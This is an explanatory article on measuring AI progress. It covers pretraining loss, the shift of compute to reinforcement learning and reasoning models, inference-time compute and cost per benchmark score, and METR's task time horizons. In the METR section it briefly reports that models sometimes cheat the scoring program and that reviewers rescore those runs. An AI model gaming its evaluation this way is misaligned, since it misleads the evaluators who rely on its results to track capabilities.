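There are good reasons not to rely on this calculation. Hoffmann's team fitted those exponents to general text, not to one company's code, and better training data may have lowered the minimum loss that later models could reach. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its chart understates the improvement. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*,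 would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP instead of dates. Without such a plot, or the forecasts that OpenAI made before training GPT-4.5, the claim that loss had stopped following the scaling curve remains unproven.

### Where the compute went instead

To people who followed training compute, OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 looked like an admission that scaling had stalled. Each full GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

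Their explanation is relative cost. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all the training that comes after it. Then new reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. If a developer had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million and tripling post-training only another $4 million, so the developer would choose post-training if it did as much good.

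Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, so that $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match the results of the larger budget. It calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the figure varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data to do so while competitors were gaining on it. Scaling post-training instead of pretraining could also only hold down total training compute temporarily. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap with pretraining in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would add substantially to the total. Epoch AI therefore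 expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

OpenAI was pursuing reasoning models well before Orion's disappointing results. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 a project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale the training of reasoning models. So more than a year before the November reports, OpenAI had a reason to move compute away from pretraining even if pretraining had not failed.

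The claim that companies had found a better use for compute is the best supported of the four. According to oaoage, Anthropic published figures in December 2026 that compare the base-model loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index, a single number estimated from many benchmarks.

| Model | Base-model loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
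| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss by a clear margin and beats GPT-4o on the index by 10 points. The reasoning model o3 has almost exactly the same loss as GPT-4o but beats it by 22 points, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o shows that scaling up pretraining still worked, while comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 shows that bigger pretraining runs had stopped producing the best models.

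In the late-2024 debate, "There is no wall" was a reasonable summary of loss as a function of compute and of the best available model's scores over time, while "Pretraining has plateaued" reasonably described loss over time among the models OpenAI had released. GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91 in March 2023, and GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 more than a year later. But Erdil estimates that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth the size of GPT-4, so there was little reason to expect a much lower loss. The small change reflects OpenAI's decision to sell smaller and cheaper models at least as much as any limit on what larger ones could do.

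The same pattern appears in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates, for open-weight models, how much progress of this kind does not show up in loss. Among reasoning models whose base models had equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other data. As Ivanov says, it is uncertain whether the result holds for closed frontier models.

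### Data, money and pretraining since 2025

There was some evidence that data was running out. According to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model*, a June 2024 paper estimated that AI companies would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. OpenAI had tried to make up for the shortage by pretraining Orion partly on synthetic data, and employees said this made it too similar to earlier models.

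Amodei said in 2024 that a leading model cost about $100 million to train and that the figure would reach $100 billion in the coming years, which gave investors a reason to ask what each increase in spending would bring. Companies did hold back on training compute for individual models. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. But it also cites projections in which OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rises from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Much of OpenAI's spending went on experiments that aren't counted in the training compute of any released model.

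Pretraining showed signs of improving again in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3. Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead of the Gemini programme, credited better pretraining as well as better post-training, and said the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. A year earlier, Gemini had been one of the three disappointments in Bloomberg's report. However, Vinyals was praising his own company's product, and he didn't provide a loss curve.

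OpenAI's figures are better evidence. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change in pretraining over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which is close to what the pessimists of 2024 described.

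The pessimists were wrong to infer that pretraining was finished. The model that reached 0.76 also began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, which no one could have predicted from the loss formula at that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A small fall in loss can matter a great deal to users or hardly at all, and the curve does not show which in advance.

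The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits testing on a small amount of data. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026, gives OpenAI's chart some support by showing that Anthropic's losses have also fallen over time. Its author, Jared Kaplan, led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕見公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a large further drop in an unreleased Anthropic model from November. Each company tests on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

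But the recent gains don't settle the old argument about scale, because they may have come more from better methods and data than from larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, from 2025, is five times that figure. Raschka attributes some of the progress in pretraining to unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to put in the training data. If he is right, the laboratories got around the shortage of data by making better use of what they had, as Sutskever had said was possible.

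Better pretraining also improves models' ability to reason, which reinforcement learning was supposed to supply. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI models with a lower base loss were better at solving problems without writing out intermediate steps. Some changes in architecture helped too. In 2024, reinforcement learning had looked like a substitute for larger pretraining runs. By late 2026, models could internally do some of the reasoning that o1 had to write out, as a by-product of pretraining, and a chart of inference-time compute would not record this improvement.

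## Inference-time compute and reasoning models

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same base-model loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on a capability index, partly because it writes more text before it answers. Writing more text increases inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses for one request. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model that writes 30,000 tokens instead of 1,000 uses about 30 times as much inference-time compute with the same parameters.

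### Ways to spend compute on an answer

A model can write a longer chain of thought, the intermediate text in which it works through a problem. It can also draft an answer and then revise it. Both methods are sequential, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Alternatively, a developer can put the same question to the model many times in parallel and choose among the answers. One method is majority vote. Even if the model gets a sum right only 40 per cent of the time, the correct answer can still win nearly every vote, as long as the wrong answers rarely agree with each other. Another method is best-of-N sampling, in which a checker scores all N attempts and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The checker may be a second model or, for computer code, a set of tests.

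In tree search, the checker scores unfinished solutions too, and the system drops weak ones and extends strong ones. In a team of agents, many copies of a model split a job, use tools and exchange results. Ord describes two very capable swarms from OpenAI, one made up of 1,200 agents that had started in separate evaluations.

The best method depends on whether tokens or time is scarcer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting on mathematics problems. Longer reasoning needed fewer tokens for a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran in parallel.

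### Trading training for search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far training compute and inference compute can replace each other in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself, using a tree search to look ahead at possible moves. Each pair of networks then played 1,024 matches, and Jones used the results to give the networks Elo ratings. On this scale, which comes from chess, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

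During training, the search always covered 64 positions. For the test, Jones varied this number from 1 to 512. On a 9 × 9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed a network to reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. Jones had thought of test-time compute as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in all of them.

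Language models do not have such a simple exchange rate. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 high-school math competition problems. They fine-tuned the model to revise its answers and trained a checker to score individual steps. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

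Snell and colleagues found that easy problems benefited most from revision, and harder ones from a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched the performance of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256. But they left out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts, far more than the method saved.

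They then compared the small model, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. To make the comparison fair, both had to use the same total FLOP. If N is the small model's parameter count, D the number of training tokens, T the number of tokens the small model would normally write over its lifetime, and k the factor by which it may exceed that number, then

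6ND + k × 2NT = 14 × (6ND + 2NT)

k = 14 + 39 × D/T.

The allowance k depends heavily on how much people will use the model. Snell and colleagues tried three values of T/D:

| Tokens written ÷ training tokens | Extra inference compute the small model may use (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

At the lightest load, the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems. The large model was usually better under heavy load and on the hardest problems, where extra inference compute hardly helped. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not "1-to-1 exchangeable".

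### How reinforcement learning produced o1

Snell's team had to fine-tune its model because ordinary language models were poor at revising their own work. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach revision more generally. In a typical setup, the model writes 16 attempts at a problem and a program checks the final answers. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If attempts that double-check a step succeed more often, double-checking becomes more common, without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

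OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in September 2024, reports that the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a new approach when the current one fails. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search, meaning that the model explores alternatives within a single chain of thought, without a separate search program.

Reinforcement learning involves generating a huge number of answers, but that compute counts as training. The developer pays for it once, and it changes the model's parameters, whereas answering users does not. At first, reinforcement learning took little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75 per cent of what it had used for pretraining.

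OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute, both on logarithmic axes. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line on each, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes.

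GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent. A vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83 per cent, and a learned scoring function that chose from 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 per cent. A version of o1 trained further in programming scored 213 points under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

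### o3 on ARC-AGI at two budgets

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. The solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published that December by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, gives results for an early version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of compute.

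| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

The larger budget used about 172 times as much compute and solved about 12 more puzzles. Each additional puzzle cost roughly $38,000, whereas ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

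The dollar figures have changed much more than the scores. ARC Prize first estimated that the larger run cost around $3,000 per puzzle, then revised this to possibly $30,000 in March 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. OpenAI had set no price for the model, so ARC Prize used o1-pro's price. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives $4,560 per puzzle.

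One row of its table seems not to have been updated in the last revision. It lists $66,772 for the smaller budget on 400 public puzzles, although 111 million tokens at $80 per million would cost about $8,900. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave the original figure for the same run as $6,677.

OpenAI had trained the tested model on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training puzzles and never released that version. The Decoder reported that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41 per cent at low effort and 53 per cent at medium effort. The unreleased version had scored 76 and 88 per cent, so a chart that labels all four results "o3" would show scores from 41 to 88 per cent under one name.

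### How far reinforcement learning scales

Pretraining losses follow power laws, but a success rate cannot rise above 100 per cent. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore fitted an S-shaped curve. With C for reinforcement learning compute and R for the success rate,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness. If B is 1, the model makes 91 per cent of its possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99 per cent at a hundred times C_mid.

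The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the compute. A levelling-off curve therefore shows the limit of one combination of model, data and method, and another combination may go higher.

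The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a line to this part, where each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds a fixed amount to the score. The amount depends on the model's size and how much pretraining it had. OpenAI's straight lines for o1 are consistent with this middle part, and they don't show where the ceiling is.

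Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses those lines to examine how much of the improvement came from longer answers. Ord found that 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord found a similar slope in OpenAI's training curve for o3. The o3 model had about ten times the reinforcement learning of o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, which is also consistent with this pattern.

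Ord makes a related point about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from Sonnet 3.6. At equal length, its answers were only somewhat better than Sonnet 3.6's, and most of its advantage came from chains of thought about 30 times longer.

If Ord is right, reinforcement learning improved models for little extra compute only while it was a tiny part of training. xAI's launch chart suggests that Grok 4, in July 2025, already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

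In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs but doubts the factor of 10,000. That figure rests on slopes Ord read off a few points on OpenAI's charts, and better algorithms change the slope. In Khatri's experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one. Epoch AI adds that models could not do some tasks with any amount of inference compute until they were trained with reinforcement learning.

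It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from training and how much from longer chains of reasoning. Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of 30 times as many tokens only because training had taught it to. Either alone would have achieved much less, so any percentage assigned to each is partly a convention.

### A model as a curve

A model no longer has a single score once developers can choose how much compute it uses to answer a question. *SETS* (2025) defines a curve that shows the best score a method can reach within each compute budget, using any of its settings. The curves for two methods may cross, so which method scores higher can depend on the budget.

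Two imaginary models attempt the same 100 tasks, and a perfect checker detects any correct answer. Each attempt costs 10 cents. Model A has a 90 per cent chance per attempt of solving each of 60 tasks and no chance of solving the other 40. Model B has a 30 per cent chance per attempt on every task. After n independent attempts at each task, A is expected to solve 60 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) tasks and B is expected to solve 100 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

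| Attempts | Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | 54 | 30 |
| 2 | $0.20 | 59 | 51 |
| 3 | $0.30 | 60 | 66 |
| 10 | $1.00 | 60 | 97 |

A is far ahead of B at 10 cents but far behind at a dollar. If B's owner halved its price, B would overtake A below 20 cents, without any change in either model.

The ranking of real models can also reverse as the number of attempts increases. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open-weight models on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared them with the versions before training. The trained model usually solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original solved more when each had 1,024 attempts. Training had narrowed the range of approaches, with the average number of distinct strategies in a set of attempts falling from 3.24 to 2.66 on 240 questions. The reversal did not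 occur on a planning puzzle that the original rarely solved, where training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024.

Some evaluators set a token limit. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens for most attempts. A limit like this puts all models under the same conditions, but it measures each model's performance at an arbitrary amount of compute and penalises any model that needs more tokens.

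Others report cost. ARC Prize now requires a measure of efficiency, such as cost per task, beside every score, and its public leaderboard limited each run to $10,000. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, uses cost per task as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find the cheapest model at each level of capability. Buyers care about cost, but the o3 figures show how much it can change while the computation stays the same.

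A third practice is to report the best score regardless of what the model cost to run. OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting unless it stated otherwise, and Epoch AI tracks the frontier of its capability index by the highest-scoring model at each date, with no column for the cost of running it. The best score is the right number for judging whether any model can do a dangerous task at all, but as a record of progress it doesn't separate improvements in models from increases in spending on running them.

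*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tries to measure how much agents' Elo ratings rise as they use more tokens. It compares them with a simple baseline that starts afresh many times and keeps the best attempt. An agent with ten times as many independent attempts as an equal opponent has a 10 in 11 chance of producing the best one. Those odds of ten to one are worth 400 Elo points, so the baseline gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute. An agent that gains less than that by working longer would do better to start afresh repeatedly, provided there is a way to pick out the best attempt.

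### The falling price of a given score

Researchers can also fix the score and track the cost of reaching it. Roodman and Bye did this for five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026). They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47 per cent each quarter, or by a factor of 13 each year. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level, the cost of scoring 75 per cent was about $0.30 per question in January 2025 and fell to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

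The cost of reaching a given score falls at different rates by subject, from a factor of 7 to 10 a year on games to a factor of 16 to 19 a year on mathematics. The decline also slows over time, from a factor of 75 a year just after a model first reaches the score to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

Cheaper tokens are only part of the explanation. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three, according to Epoch AI.

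Other estimates differ widely, partly because they hold different things constant. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 list prices and found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40 per cent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu's data did not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but they covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, so they cannot refute Epoch AI's estimate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also adjusts for speed and other features, and weights models by use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, as Roodman and Bye do.

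| Estimate | Quantity | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu | List price per token at equal capability | 1.7 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price at equal capability, speed and other features | 3.4 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given benchmark score | 5–10 |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of a given benchmark score | 13 |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given index level | about 30 |

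Dollars form a ratio scale, so "13 times cheaper" has a clear meaning for a given score on a given test, but not for AI in general. The price of a score also cannot measure abilities that no model has reached, because they have no price.

### One total for training and inference

Training and inference compute can be added because both are measured in FLOP, but a total that includes the inference for only one answer is almost entirely training compute. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a 30,000-token answer takes 6 × 10¹⁵, a billionth as much. Going from 1,000 tokens to 30,000 might transform the model's score but would hardly change the total.

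Including the compute for every answer the model ever gives creates the opposite problem. After a billion such answers the total has doubled, although the model is no better than on its first day. Training happens once for all users, but each answer adds more compute. A total over the model's lifetime therefore depends on how much people use it as well as on its ability.

A better version of the proposal would weight the two kinds of compute by how much each contributes. In Hex this works. Since ten times the training replaces about 15 times the search, a network's strength stays the same as long as

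training compute × (search compute)^0.85

stays the same. Jones's results thus supply a single combined quantity for one program and one game.

The formula could measure AI progress only if its exponent held elsewhere. At Jones's rate, 100 times as much training is worth about 225 times as much search. Ord, who also draws on a later estimate, uses a figure of about 1,000 for language models. The rate may also vary within a single system. In the simplified mathematical model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), the best split of a budget between training and inference changes as training proceeds.

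FLOP may also be the wrong unit for the inference half, because generating tokens one after another depends heavily on how fast chips read memory and communicate with each other. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that accounts for both speeds. By that estimate, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

For some tasks, extra inference compute cannot be converted into an equivalent increase in model size. On the hardest fifth of the mathematics problems in Snell's study, a smaller model given 258 times the usual inference compute still did worse than a larger model.

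## Task time horizons

Unlike training compute and inference-time compute, which measure inputs, the time horizon measures the work a model can do. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can be expected to complete 50% of the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues.

METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person that long. People often mistake this figure for the length of time a model can work on its own. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

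### From tasks to a horizon

The task suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a human from about a second to 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or a failure.

To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it and times them, usually collecting about four attempts. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make the tasks about 25 per cent longer overall. METR had no usable times for 29 per cent of the tasks, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

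METR then gives the model the same instructions, along with software that lets it use tools and work in steps. The model attempts each task six to eight times, with limits on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program and rescore any they find.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, h the model's 50 per cent horizon and β the slope, then

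probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β, and their logarithm falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. When t equals h, the probability is one half. For a probability of 80 per cent the odds must be 4, so

80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Two published horizons are enough to recover the slope. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's results for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. That gives

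25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β)

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 = 0.81.

With this slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by 2^−0.81, or about 0.57. The curve as a whole falls quite gently:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
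| 40 hours | 9% |

A 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take humans two hours could mean that the model solves half of them every time, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR's results for GPT-5 fall in between. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 models. If repeated attempts were independent, about 60 per cent of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 per cent were. The time a task takes humans therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

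### Changes of task suite

The March 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its suite had 170 tasks. For version 1.1 of the suite, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

The new suite changed the recent trend more than the long-term trend. The last column of the table shows the version 1.1 doubling times as yearly growth.

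| Models released | Doubling time in days, original suite (95% interval) | Doubling time in days, version 1.1 (95% interval) | Yearly growth, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17× |

The figures in the first row agree closely partly because of how METR joined the series. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, because they would have needed significant changes to the software that connects models to tools, so the version 1.1 trend uses their old values. Developers had withdrawn some other models altogether, so METR could not test them on the new tasks, whereas NOAA could recompute its old carbon dioxide values.

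Among the models METR reran, the older models' horizons mostly fell and the newer models' rose. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5 went from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considered the suite better overall and worth "this slight change in the quantity being estimated", whereas no revision of the carbon dioxide scale changed the quantity being measured.

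METR had changed its evaluation software as well as its tasks, so it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes with the old software to 270 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. METR concluded that the software accounted for only a small share of the changes in its estimates and the new tasks for much more.

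By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the task suite to measure well. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and some that depend on judgment. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

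A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than version 1.1's figure since 2024 and shorter than its figure since 2023. Because both the tasks and the models have changed, we can't tell from this comparison whether growth sped up or slowed down. News reports of the update also said the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That matches version 1.1's figure since 2023, but the original paper's headline figure was seven months.

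### One horizon is rough, the trend less so

Estimates of a single model's horizon are imprecise. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa writes that the true value could just as well be 3.5 hours as 6.5. METR calculates such intervals by drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample. The intervals therefore reflect chance in which tasks METR wrote, which METR regards as the largest source of uncertainty.

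The choice of analysis matters too, especially near the top of the suite. Alexander Barry, writing for METR in March 2026, reanalysed Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon:

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
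| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, extra successes lower the model's horizon, a counterintuitive result that comes from the shape of the curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when Opus 4.6 fails a few of them, the fit has to become flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to pull it down sooner. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

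The private tasks are the 85 per cent of the suite that METR has not published. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a few published machine-learning tasks, and leaving these out lowered its time horizon by nearly five hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. Barry suspects that the model is good at this type of problem, and that the large shift shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

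Errors in task lengths are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80 per cent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of some of the tasks that appear longest, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. To correct for this, Barry adds noise to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to zero noise. He does not consider the correction conclusive, and could not rule out any reduction in the horizon between zero and 60 per cent.

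Much of the possible error in task lengths would not affect the measured growth rate. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. A tenfold error would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by only 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months per doubling.

In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

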